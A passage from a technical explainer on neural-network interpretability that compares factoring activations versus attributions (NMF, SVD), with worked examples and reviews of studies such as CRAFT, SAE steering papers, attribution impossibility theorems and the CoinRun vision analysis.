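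That summary gives the wrong outputs, even though it looks good. The factor turns inputs 1 and 3 into the same three numbers, (4.09, 0.77, 0.77), so the predicted output for both is 3 × 0.77 − 2 × 0.77 = 0.77, while the true outputs are 6 and −4.

The gradient table has four identical rows, so one factor, (0, 3, −2), reproduces it exactly with a loading of 1 on every input. The factor correctly shows that increasing *h*₂ and decreasing *h*₃ raises the output, but its loading does not distinguish the inputs.

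The squared attributions sum to 65. The best single factor consists of *h*₂ alone, with loadings of 6, 3, 0 and 0, and captures 45 of the 65, or 69%. The activation factor captured a larger share of its own table, but this factor explains inputs 1 and 2 exactly. It misses inputs 3 and 4 completely, and a second factor, consisting of *h*₃ alone, accounts for them.

| Factorization | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Total squared error |
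|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 6 | 3 | −4 | −2 | |
| One activation factor | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 62.7 |
| One attribution factor | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Two activation factors (SVD) | 5.77 | 3.24 | −4.23 | −1.76 | 0.2 |
| Two activation factors (NMF) | 5.14 | 3.31 | −3.43 | −1.69 | 1.3 |
| Two attribution factors | 6 | 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Guessing zero for every input would give an error of 65, so the single activation factor is barely better than no explanation. Two activation factors give a small error, because the second one from SVD is the contrast between *h*₂ and *h*₃, and three would give no error. Attributions therefore have an advantage when there are few factors, which is the usual situation. An analyst who wants six groups from a layer of 500 channels has too few to use several of them on activity that has no effect on the target.

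The example slightly disadvantages activations because *h*₁ never changes. If the analyst first subtracts each component's average, *h*₁ drops out, and a single factor plus the averages predicts 5.75, 3.25, −4.25 and −1.75. These predictions are far better than those from one attribution factor. But subtracting averages removes irrelevant activity only if it is constant. If *h*₁ varied widely between inputs for reasons unrelated to the target, it would still dominate the adjusted table. The subtraction also creates negative entries, which rules out NMF.

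### The attribution of a factor

A short piece of algebra connects the three tables. For one input, let *h* be the activations and *g* the gradients. A factorization of the activations writes *h* as a sum of factors plus a leftover *e*:

*h* = Σₖ *uₖvₖ* + *e*

where *vₖ* is the direction of factor *k* and *uₖ* is its loading on this input. Taking the dot product of both sides with the gradient gives

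*h* · *g* = Σₖ *uₖ*(*vₖ* · *g*) + *e* · *g*

The left side is the sum of all the attributions. So the attribution of a factor is its loading times the dot product of its direction with the gradient. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives this rule in a footnote for any linear combination of activations. The loading is how strongly the factor is present, and the dot product is how much the target would change per unit of the factor. The rule also holds for integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, with *g* as the average gradient along the path.

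On input 1, the single activation factor has a loading of 4.23 and a dot product with the gradient of 0.182, so it contributes 0.77 to the output. The remaining 5.23 comes from *e* · *g*, the dot product of the leftover activation and the gradient. Factoring activations makes the leftover as short as possible, but only the part of it along the gradient affects the output. Here the leftover has length 1.45 and the gradient has length 3.61, so the output error could be at most about 5.24, which is almost exactly the actual error. A factorization can therefore reconstruct 93% of the squared activations and still lose most of what affects the target.

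When the gradient is the same for every input, factoring attributions is the same as multiplying each column of the activation table by its gradient and then factoring the result. Squared errors in the activation of component *i* are then weighted by *gᵢ*², which in the example is 0 for *h*₁, 9 for *h*₂ and 4 for *h*₃. A compromise that gives weight α to the activations and β to the attributions would weight these errors by α + β*gᵢ*², so every component keeps some weight.

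Attributions also don't depend on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The neuron's activation becomes ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller, so its attribution, the product of the two, stays the same. But in a factorization that minimizes squared error, the neuron's entries would count 100 times more in the activation table and 100 times less in the gradient table.

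### When the tables agree

If every component has the same gradient on every input, the attribution table is a multiple of the activation table, so the two have the same factors. Similarly, if every component is always equally active, attributions and gradients have the same factors.

Activations and attributions agree more weakly when each component has the same nonzero gradient on every input, but the gradients differ between components. Both tables then need the same number of factors for an exact reconstruction, and multiplying each factor's entries by the components' gradients turns an exact factorization of the activations into one of the attributions. Approximate solutions with fewer factors can still differ. In the four-input example, *h*₁ has a gradient of zero, so it drops out of the attributions, which need only two factors instead of three.

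Attributions can need more factors than activations. Suppose two components both have an activation of 1 on every input, and the target is the score of whichever class the network ranked highest. If that score depends only on the first component for half the inputs and only on the second for the other half, one factor reproduces the activations, but the attributions need two. The second factor reflects a real difference in what the scores depended on, but it doesn't help an analyst who only wants to know what the layer detected.

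### Factoring the activations first and scoring the factors afterwards

An analyst can also factor the activations and then measure how much each factor matters to the output. The factors still describe what the network detected, and they don't change with the target. One factorization can therefore serve a thousand class scores, whereas attributions need a new table for each.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind for image classifiers. It starts with all the images that the network assigned to one class, including misclassified ones, because leaving those out would hide biases and failures. It takes random crops of these images, resizes them, runs them through the network up to a chosen layer, and averages each channel over all positions. It then factors the resulting table with NMF. The paper calls the factors concepts, and those for the class "chain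 saw" included the engine, the blade, a human head, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new image, the method keeps the concepts fixed and looks for the non-negative loadings that best reproduce the image's activations.

The second stage is needed because concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones that determine the network's classifications. An earlier method, TCAV, scored a concept by its directional derivative, which is the *vₖ* · *g* of the formula above without the loading. Fel and colleagues objected that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and more so the further the layer is from the output. They used total Sobol indices instead, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis:

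1. Multiply each concept's loading by a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Rebuild the activations from the altered loadings and run the rest of the network.
3. Repeat many times, and compute the average share of the output's variance that remains when only one concept varies. That share is the concept's index.

A concept with no effect on the output has an index of zero. Because the index includes a concept's interactions with the others, it can detect effects that a single gradient would miss, such as those of two concepts that can each substitute for the other.

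But an index based on variance has no sign. If the target is linear, a factor's index is its squared attribution divided by the sum of all the squared attributions. The two SVD factors of the four-input example have attributions of 0.77 and 5 on input 1, and 0.77 and −5 on input 3. The indices are about 2% and 98% on both inputs, even though the second factor pushes the output up on input 1 and down on input 3. To tell whether a factor counted for or against the output, one also needs its attribution.

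Fel and colleagues tested the ranking by deleting concepts in order of importance, or adding them back, on more than 100,000 images. Class scores changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's. They also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the network's decisions on new images. On a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, people with CRAFT were 1.53 times as accurate as people with no explanation, compared with 1.34 times for the best heatmap method. On photographs of leaves, the difference was tiny (1.15 compared with 1.13). On two species of fox, people did worse with CRAFT than without it (0.87), and no method helped.

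Some concepts remained hard to interpret, because networks merge concepts in layers closer to the output. For those, the method takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factors their activations again at an earlier layer. Non-experts asked to spot the odd one out among five crops were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could easily be chance.

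The weakness of this route is that the first stage fixes the groups. In the four-input example, the single activation factor groups *h*₂ and *h*₃ with equal weight. On input 1, the factor's share of *h*₂ adds 2.32 to the output and its share of *h*₃ subtracts 1.54. No later score for the factor as a whole can separate these two effects. Using more factors helps, and running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations shows whether more are needed. If the output is 0.77 instead of the real 6, the groups have lost information that the output depends on.

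### Detecting a concept and driving the output

The choice matters more if strongly active components often have little effect on the output. Two studies from 2025 examined how often this happens in language models, mostly using features from sparse autoencoders.

One reason to expect a difference is that an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. The encoder's weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder's weights determine its direction. Because an SAE also expresses the activations as a sum of loadings times directions, a feature's attribution follows the same formula as a factor's, with *uₖ* coming from the encoder and *vₖ* from the decoder.

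In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score for how well it detects tokens and an output score for how well it drives the model's output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most, found by comparing its decoder direction directly with the model's output vectors. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became.

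They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and with enough amplification the text collapsed into repetitions of "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced coherent text about hair.

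The input score measures only whether a feature detects the same tokens that it promotes, so an excellent detector that promotes different tokens scores zero. The list of 20 tokens also reflects only a feature's direct effect on the output, whereas early features act largely through later layers. The low scores in the middle layers may therefore be due to the limits of the measure as much as to the features.

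In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) studied the same question by comparing written descriptions of features. Researchers commonly show a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask it for a description. The study compared these descriptions with ones based on the tokens a feature promotes. To test a description, the researchers amplified the feature, let the model write, and asked a second model which of three sets of text matched the description. The other two sets came from amplifying random features. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, the second model chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions from activating texts, and 55% and 57% of the time with the two kinds of output-based descriptions. Guessing would score 33%.

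Labels from activating texts did better, as expected, at predicting which inputs activate a feature. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they make sense because the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

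Both studies support the distinction between detecting and driving. They offer less support for attributions specifically, because both tests amplify a feature and observe the effect. This is closer to what gradients measure, which is how changing a feature would change the behaviour. The hair feature may be able to drive the output on many texts, but its attribution from a zero baseline is 0 on a sentence where it is inactive.

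The practical value of the output score is also less certain than it first appeared. Arad and colleagues used it to choose which features to amplify when steering a model's text towards a concept. They report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but that figure compares their results with the benchmark's published scores. In their own rerun, filtering features by output score raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B (a gain of 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Steering by prompt alone scored above 1.07 at both layers.

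Two later papers report better filters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its tokens, and outperformed the output score on three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge features from descriptions of both their inputs and their effects. The test used 500 concept-feature pairs in Gemma-2 2B and combined the steering scores from stricter and looser filters. The new filter scored 30.5% higher than the output score and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. Knowing a feature's effect on the output seems useful, but the output score is only a rough measure of it because it relies on one neutral prompt.

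### Co-active neurons that steer well

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025; also ACL 2026), Shafran, Geiger and Geva found that factoring activations alone gave good control over the output. This suggests that detecting and driving are not always separate.

They factored the activations of the blocks of ordinary neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. These activations can be negative, so they used semi-non-negative factorization, which requires the loadings to be zero or positive but lets the factors have either sign. They kept only the largest entries of each factor and set the rest to zero, so each factor is a sparse group of neurons that tend to be active together. The procedure uses no gradients or attributions. The block's output weights then convert each group into the direction it writes to the residual stream.

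The steering test amplified each of 100 factors per layer while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and a language model graded the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the factor's concept. The factors beat SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a method that needs labelled examples of each concept. The factors did about as well as large public SAEs at distinguishing texts with a concept from texts without it.

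The factors for the seven days of the week, found from activity patterns alone, contained neurons with a clear and fairly specific effect on the output. The factors shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six.

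The comparison with SAEs leaves open how the factors would compare with the best SAE features, because Shafran and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each large SAE. Many of these probably detect a concept without steering the output toward it, since even a lenient output-score filter discarded about 60% of features in the sample that Arad and colleagues studied. The factors weren't filtered either, so the comparison is fair for average members of each set. Shafran and colleagues also trained small SAEs on the same data with the same number of features, and these also did worse than the factors, which strengthens the result. They tested fewer than 500 factors per layer, and whether the method works with thousands is unknown.

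The steering results from Shafran and colleagues are good evidence that factoring activations is often enough to find groups with a real effect. But steering shows what a group can do when someone amplifies it. The study did not measure how much of a particular output the factors accounted for, or factor attributions for comparison. A strong pattern of activity may matter a great deal to some outputs and not at all to the one being explained.

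Activations are a sensible first choice for finding directions to steer with or for cataloguing what a layer detects, especially if the analyst can work with many factors. Attributions are better for a short account of one or a few outputs. Gradients suit someone looking for the smallest change that would alter a decision, because they include components that are currently inactive.

### The impossibility theorems

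A more fundamental objection applies to attributions themselves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at a task people often use them for. Their theorems cover any method that satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity. Linearity means that if the target is a sum of separate functions of each variable, a variable's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

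The task is to work out how the target behaves when one variable moves a little from its present value and the others stay fixed. For example, does the target rise or fall? The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two candidate behaviours. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first candidate is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed rate when the second is. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the attribution alone can offer a better trade-off.

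The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. A case with one variable makes this easy to see. Let the present value be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the attribution to equal *F*(1) − *F*(0). Compare two functions:

- The first is *F*(*x*) = *x*.
- The second rises with slope 1.5 from 0 to a peak of 1.2 at *x* = 0.8, then falls with slope −1.

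Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at *x* = 1, so both get an attribution of 1. But a small increase in *x* raises the first function and lowers the second. The gradient distinguishes them because it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the target is sensitive to a variable, provided the change in that variable is small enough.

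The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to vary freely there. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods handle linear models correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in at least a quarter of cases even for the simple family *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random and a suitable baseline. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every test, integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to chance at predicting whether raising a variable would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near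 chance. The variables in those tests were inputs, such as single pixels. The effects of components in a late hidden layer may be easier to predict, because less of the network lies between them and the output, but they did not test that.

Whether this counts against attributions as an account of present behaviour depends on what someone infers from them. In both functions above, the variable accounts for 1 of the output compared with a baseline of zero, since moving *x* to 0 lowers either function by 1. The theorem does not affect that claim. But increasing the variable slightly would raise the output of only one of the functions, and the theorem shows that the attribution gives no grounds for predicting such a rise.

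In practice, people easily infer the second claim from the first. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome. In the four-input example, *h*₃ has an attribution of zero on input 1, yet raising *h*₃ by 1 would lower the output by 2. With several components, even the effect of removing one can differ from its attribution. In the capped sum, each unit had a share of 0.5, but removing either one left the output unchanged. The theorems are a good reason not to use a factor's share to predict the effect of changing that factor, though they give no reason to stop factoring attributions.

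As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model repeatedly with altered values. Suppose the output can change no faster than the variables do, and the analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in them can move the output by more than 1%. For one variable, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five runs. For ten variables that may change together, they estimate that a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. If the number of runs grows at that rate, six factors would need several hundred, while 500 separate channels would need too many to be practical.

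## Factoring attributions into a few groups

An attribution table for a single image can have 100,000 entries, which a handful of factors can only approximate. Running the factorization takes a few lines of code. The harder choices are how to arrange the table beforehand and what to do with whatever the factors miss. In outline, the analyst does the following:

1. Choose a sample of inputs and compute one layer's attributions to the target on each.
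2. Flatten each block of attributions into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and stack the tables.
3. Make every entry non-negative while keeping a record of the signs.
4. Choose the number of factors.
5. Run NMF.
6. Subtract the reconstruction from the original table and show the remainder next to the groups.

### Building the table

A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels gives a matrix with 500 columns and 196 rows for one image, or 196,000 rows for a thousand images. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) stacked the activations of several images in this way before applying NMF, and noted that reordering the rows would not affect the result. The factorization therefore does not depend on which positions are neighbours.

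Channels stay as columns because a channel is the same detector at every position and in every image. Putting a factor's loadings back on the grid gives a heatmap of where that group of channels contributed. Grouping by channel works less well when a channel represents different things in different places. CoinRun displays the agent's speed in the top left corner of the screen, and *Understanding RL Vision* found that the factor for coins also responded strongly to the white square that marks full speed to the right. A factorization cannot separate the coins from the square if it ignores position.

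An analyst who wants to know where contributions tend to fall can use positions as the columns instead. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) audits image classifiers for shortcuts, which are cues that help predict the training labels but are not part of the task. Each row of its table is an image, and the columns are the regions of two non-negative contribution maps, one for the shortcut and one for the task. NMF finds spatial patterns that recur across images. One image can mix several of these patterns, whereas K-means would assign it to just one.

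The same study divides each row by its sum, so that each image's attributions total 1. Without such scaling, squared error gives more weight to inputs with large attributions. But with it, an input on which the layer contributed almost nothing counts as much as any other.

### Handling negative attributions

Any table *A* can be split into two non-negative ones:

*A* = *A*⁺ − *A*⁻

*A*⁺ keeps the positive entries and replaces the rest with zeros. *A*⁻ does the same for the negative entries, with their signs reversed. NMF can factor the two parts together, stacked vertically or horizontally.

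The two arrangements suit different patterns. Suppose two channels have attributions (4, 2) at one position and (−2, −1) at another. Both channels push in the same direction at each position, but that direction changes between positions. Stacking the positive and negative halves as rows gives non-zero entries of (4, 2) in the positive half and (2, 1) in the negative half, so a single factor (2, 1) fits both. Subtracting the factor's loadings in the negative half from those in the positive half gives a net loading of 2 at the first position and −1 at the second.

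Now suppose the attributions are (4, −2) and (2, −1), so the channels always oppose each other. Putting the positive parts and the sizes of the negative parts in separate columns turns these rows into (4, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 1), and one factor is again enough. Subtracting the second half of that factor's weights from the first half gives (2, −1), a group in which one channel raises the target and the other lowers it. The table below shows how many factors each method needs for an exact fit.

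| Method | (4, 2) and (−2, −1) | (4, −2) and (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack as rows | 1 | 2 |
| Stack as columns | 2 | 1 |
| Discard the negatives | 1, but the second position is lost | 1, but the second channel is lost |

Discarding the negatives is the simplest method and the worst for explaining an output. In both examples the attributions add up to 3, but the positive entries alone add up to 6. In the four-input example, discarding the negatives would also erase inputs 3 and 4. This method is reasonable only if the analyst wants to know what supported the output, not what counted against it.

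Hilton and colleagues stacked the positive and negative parts as rows and mentioned columns as an alternative. Rows seem the better default for images, because each group is then a plain list of channels whose sign can vary from place to place. A buzzsaw detector, for example, can have a negative attribution in one position and a positive one in another without needing two groups. Columns are preferable when the analyst expects channels to counteract each other.

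Splitting the table loses no information, but it changes the geometry. The rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, but stacking as columns turns them into (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that preprocessing activations for NMF may distort their structure in this way, and reports that most work on activations instead uses semi-non-negative factorization (semi-NMF), as Shafran and colleagues did. In the two small examples, semi-NMF needs as many factors as stacking as columns when the factors may be negative, and as many as stacking as rows when the loadings may be negative instead.

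### Choosing the number of factors and fitting them

Using more factors reduces the error but makes the explanation longer. A practical approach is to run NMF with increasing numbers of factors and stop when adding another barely reduces the error. Each number needs a fresh run, because the best five factors do not necessarily include the best four. For a layer with 32 channels, Hilton and colleagues used 4 factors in one figure and 8 when rating how interpretable the factors were.

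Classical NMF starts from random positive numbers and repeats two updates:

*U* ← *U* × (*MV*) / (*UVᵀV*)

*V* ← *V* × (*MᵀU*) / (*VUᵀU*)

*M* is the non-negative table, and the outer multiplication and division apply entry by entry. Because each update multiplies one non-negative number by another, no entry can become negative. Fel and colleagues point out that with either *U* or *V* held fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, so any solution the algorithm converges to is the best one. An analyst solves one of these convex problems to score a new input against existing groups. Finding *U* and *V* together is not convex, and different random starts can lead to different solutions.

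Even an exact solution may not be unique. For example, the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly reproduce a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), but so do the factors (2, 1) and (1, 2). The second solution mixes channels that the first keeps separate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a proof that the solution is unique if each feature has a sufficiently pure example. Adding the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) to this table would provide such examples and rule out the mixed solution, which could reproduce those rows only with negative loadings.

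*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) found that the features NMF extracted from images were stable when noise or the random start changed. Attribution tables may behave differently from images, but it is easy to check by running NMF several times on the actual table and comparing the factors. A group that appears in only one run deserves little trust.

### Keeping the remainder visible

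The remainder is *R* = *A* − *UVᵀ*, where *U* holds the net loadings. With the parts stacked as rows, the analyst can scale each factor so that its channel weights add up to 1, and multiply its loadings to compensate. If the attributions satisfy completeness, then for each input

change in the target = Σₖ (total loading of factor *k*) + (sum of *R*)

A factor's total loading is its contribution to the target, in the target's units. If the target rose by 10 and three factors have totals of 6, 3 and −1, the remainder contributes 2.

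Large positive and negative entries in the remainder can cancel, so the sum can be small even when the factors missed a lot. Also reporting the sum of the absolute values would reveal these entries, and a heatmap of the remainder shows where they are.

### One input or many

The analyst can run the procedure on one input or on thousands. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computed new groups for every image, on the grounds that groups built to explain one image would not work well on another. A few groups made for one image can fit it closely. But the first group on one image need not correspond to the first group on the next, so the analyst has to interpret each set from scratch.

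Factoring many inputs together gives one set of groups for all of them. The analyst can label a group once, follow it through a video, and test whether removing it has the expected effect on new inputs, but these shared groups fit unusual inputs less well. With 3,000 inputs in the table, a pattern that occurs in only one of them will usually end up in the remainder, even if it fully explains that input's output.

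### Factoring activations with weighted errors

A related approach factors the activations but gives more weight to errors that affect the target:

minimize Σ *g*² (*h* − *ĥ*)²

The sum runs over every entry of the table, where *h* is the activation, *g* is the gradient and *ĥ* is the reconstructed activation. Since *g*(*h* − *ĥ*) = *gh* − *gĥ*, the sum measures the error in attributions even though the factors describe activations. It also avoids the problem of signs in ReLU networks, because the activations and the squared gradients are never negative.

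Factoring with weighted errors can produce different groups than factoring plain attributions. When two components are always equally active but the target depends on only one of them at a time, the plain attributions require two factors, while the weighted method requires one.

The weighted method also yields a direction that an analyst can edit. Suppose two channels always have activations in the ratio 1 to 2, and their gradients are 3 and 1. On an input with activations (1, 2), the attributions are (3, 2) and the target is 5. The activation factor points along (1, 2), and removing that direction leaves activations of (0, 0) and a target of 0. The attribution factor points along (3, 2), and removing that direction leaves activations of about (−0.62, 0.92) and a target of −0.92. This second edit overshoots and creates a negative activation, which a ReLU layer cannot produce.

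If each channel's gradient is constant and nonzero, dividing the attribution factor's weights by the gradients recovers the right direction. Here, dividing the weights (3, 2) by the gradients (3, 1) gives (1, 2). When the gradients vary between inputs, there may be no single direction to recover. A factor with only one channel points the same way in both tables.

*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) provides some evidence for weighting errors by the gradient. It added random changes to the outputs of neuron blocks in language models and found that the size of a change generally predicted its effect on the loss poorly. A gradient-based estimate generally did better, especially in later layers and for small changes. However, this estimate adds up the signed products of change and gradient, while the weighted objective adds up their squares. The weighted objective therefore penalizes two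 errors that each raise the target by 1 as much as a pair in which one raises it by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, although the first pair raises the target by 2 and the second leaves it unchanged.

Standard NMF software can handle the weighted method only if each channel's gradient is constant. Otherwise, the software must accept a separate weight for every entry. Entries with a gradient of zero have no weight, so the factors can take arbitrary values there unless the analyst gives every entry at least a small weight.

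### Making groups fit together across layers

Groups from two layers may have little to do with each other if the analyst factors each layer separately. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed a way to make the earlier layer's groups feed naturally into the later layer's groups. It starts with *N* groups in the later layer and works backward:

1. Compute the attribution of every neuron in the earlier layer to each of the *N* groups.
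2. Split each activation in the earlier layer into *N* parts, in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions.
3. Factor the wider table, which has *N* columns for every original channel.
4. Within each factor, add up the *N* weights that belong to the same channel.

For example, an edge detector might have an activation of 6 at each of two positions, and the later layer might have one group for ears and one for snouts. At the first position, the detector's attributions to the two groups are 2 and −1, so the method splits its activation into 4 and 2. At the second position, the attributions are 0 and 3, so the parts are 0 and 6. This replaces the channel's original column, (6, 6), with two columns, (4, 0) and (2, 6), which the factorization can put in different groups. The last step works because the parts always add up to the original activation.

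The method therefore tends to separate uses of a channel that contribute to different things later in the network. But because it uses absolute values, an edge that counts against the snout group is assigned partly to snouts, as if it supported them. An analyst would have to compute the signed attribution between the finished groups to tell these cases apart. Olah and colleagues were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and expected later work to replace it.

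### The CoinRun study

*Understanding RL Vision* applies attribution-based factorization to a network trained to play CoinRun. In this game, an agent must reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The network receives one 64 × 64 image at a time, has no memory, and produces a choice of action and a value, its estimate of the chance of success. Training took about two billion time steps.

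Hilton and colleagues explained the value by applying integrated gradients to layer 2b, the third of the network's five convolutional layers, with a baseline of all zeros and ten points on the path. The value at that baseline is of the same order as its average during play, so they described a positive attribution as good news for the agent and a negative one as bad news. They sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play, spaced well apart, and factored the attributions with NMF.

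The researchers factored the attributions into four groups, which corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. When they factored the activations into sixteen groups, the first four corresponded to short walls, the speed display or left edge of the screen, long walls, and the left ends of platforms. They concluded that with few factors, attributions usually pick out more salient features than activations do, because attributions reflect whether a response matters as well as what triggers it.

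The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because factoring the activations into only four groups could have produced different groups. The full list of sixteen also contains buzzsaws, coins, and the agent or enemies moving right, so it lacks only a group for enemies moving left. The result fits the idea that attributions help most when only a few groups are allowed, although the judgement of which features were salient was informal.

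The groups helped explain particular mistakes. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. A heatmap of attributions summed over all channels could have shown where these errors came from, but not which object the network had wrongly detected.

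#### Removing a factor

To test the groups, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that the agent could no longer use one of them. For a factor with direction *v*, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

*P* = *I* − *vvᵀ* / ‖*v*‖²

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the agent to fail.

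| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw factor made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common without increasing any other kind of failure. Removing the factor for left-moving enemies mainly increased collisions with those enemies. It also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

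The agent in the last row could not see buzzsaws at all and failed because of them on 32.20% of levels, so the buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of the possible increase in these failures. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the factor does not capture.

This is strong evidence that the buzzsaw factor affects the agent's behaviour. It goes beyond the attributions, which explained the value, because the test measured the results of the agent's actions. But both edits used factors from the attributions. An activation factor for buzzsaws might have worked equally well, so the test does not show that factoring attributions was necessary.

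#### Warnings from the same study

Most attribution factors were close to a single channel, and so were most activation factors. This explains why Hilton and colleagues could remove attribution factors directly from the activations, since attribution and activation directions nearly coincide when a factor has one channel. NMF was therefore mostly selecting channels, and ranking the 32 channels by total absolute attribution might have produced a similar list. The study gives only limited evidence that the method can find groups of many channels.

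Larger groups would bring problems that single channels avoid. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) factored the weights between layers of an image classifier and found that some factors mixed features that are better kept apart. For example, one factor for a boundary-detecting neuron combined detectors for a change from high to low frequency with detectors for the reverse. They also note that factors do not line up with a network's activation functions. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so there is no simple rule for what it does to a group.

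The attributions were very concentrated. In the four-factor figure, the ten largest combinations of position and factor accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Hilton and colleagues suspected that the network recognized objects from small arrangements of pixels. In their full display, they spread the attributions over neighbouring positions to make the strength of each attribution easier to see, though this made its location less precise.

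Surprisingly, the buzzsaw factor in the same figure had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that correlated features caused this. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, which always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same value on ordinary levels, so training does little to favor one over the other. In the second case the wall's negative attribution is correct, but it doesn't mean the network treats walls as dangerous.

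The factorization worked least well on unusual images. When the network mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, most factors had large positive and negative attributions at once, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. On such images, the factors often missed a significant part of the attributions, which the display showed as an extra "residual" group. Hilton and colleagues suggested that this happened because the factorization weighted every image equally, so rare ones had little influence on the groups. Rare images are often the ones that most need explaining, and one remedy is to factor them separately.

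How well the method worked also depended on the network and its training. Hilton and colleagues had designed the network to be easier to interpret, and found it much harder to identify features in its other layers. They also trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers rated eight factors from each network. The raters judged 84% of the factors interpretable on average with 100,000 training levels, compared with 20% with 100. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. NMF produced eight factors in every case, so producing a full set doesn't show that a person can interpret them.

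## Finding groups that recur across many inputs

Hilton and colleagues learned one set of groups from thousands of game images, but the layer they used had only 32 channels, and most of the groups were close to a single channel. Two other methods look for shared groups in large image classifiers. Relevant subspace analysis (2022) finds a few directions in a layer that support a class across many images. Contribution decomposition (CODEC, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on channel contributions from 50,000 images.

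### Relevance as a product of two projections

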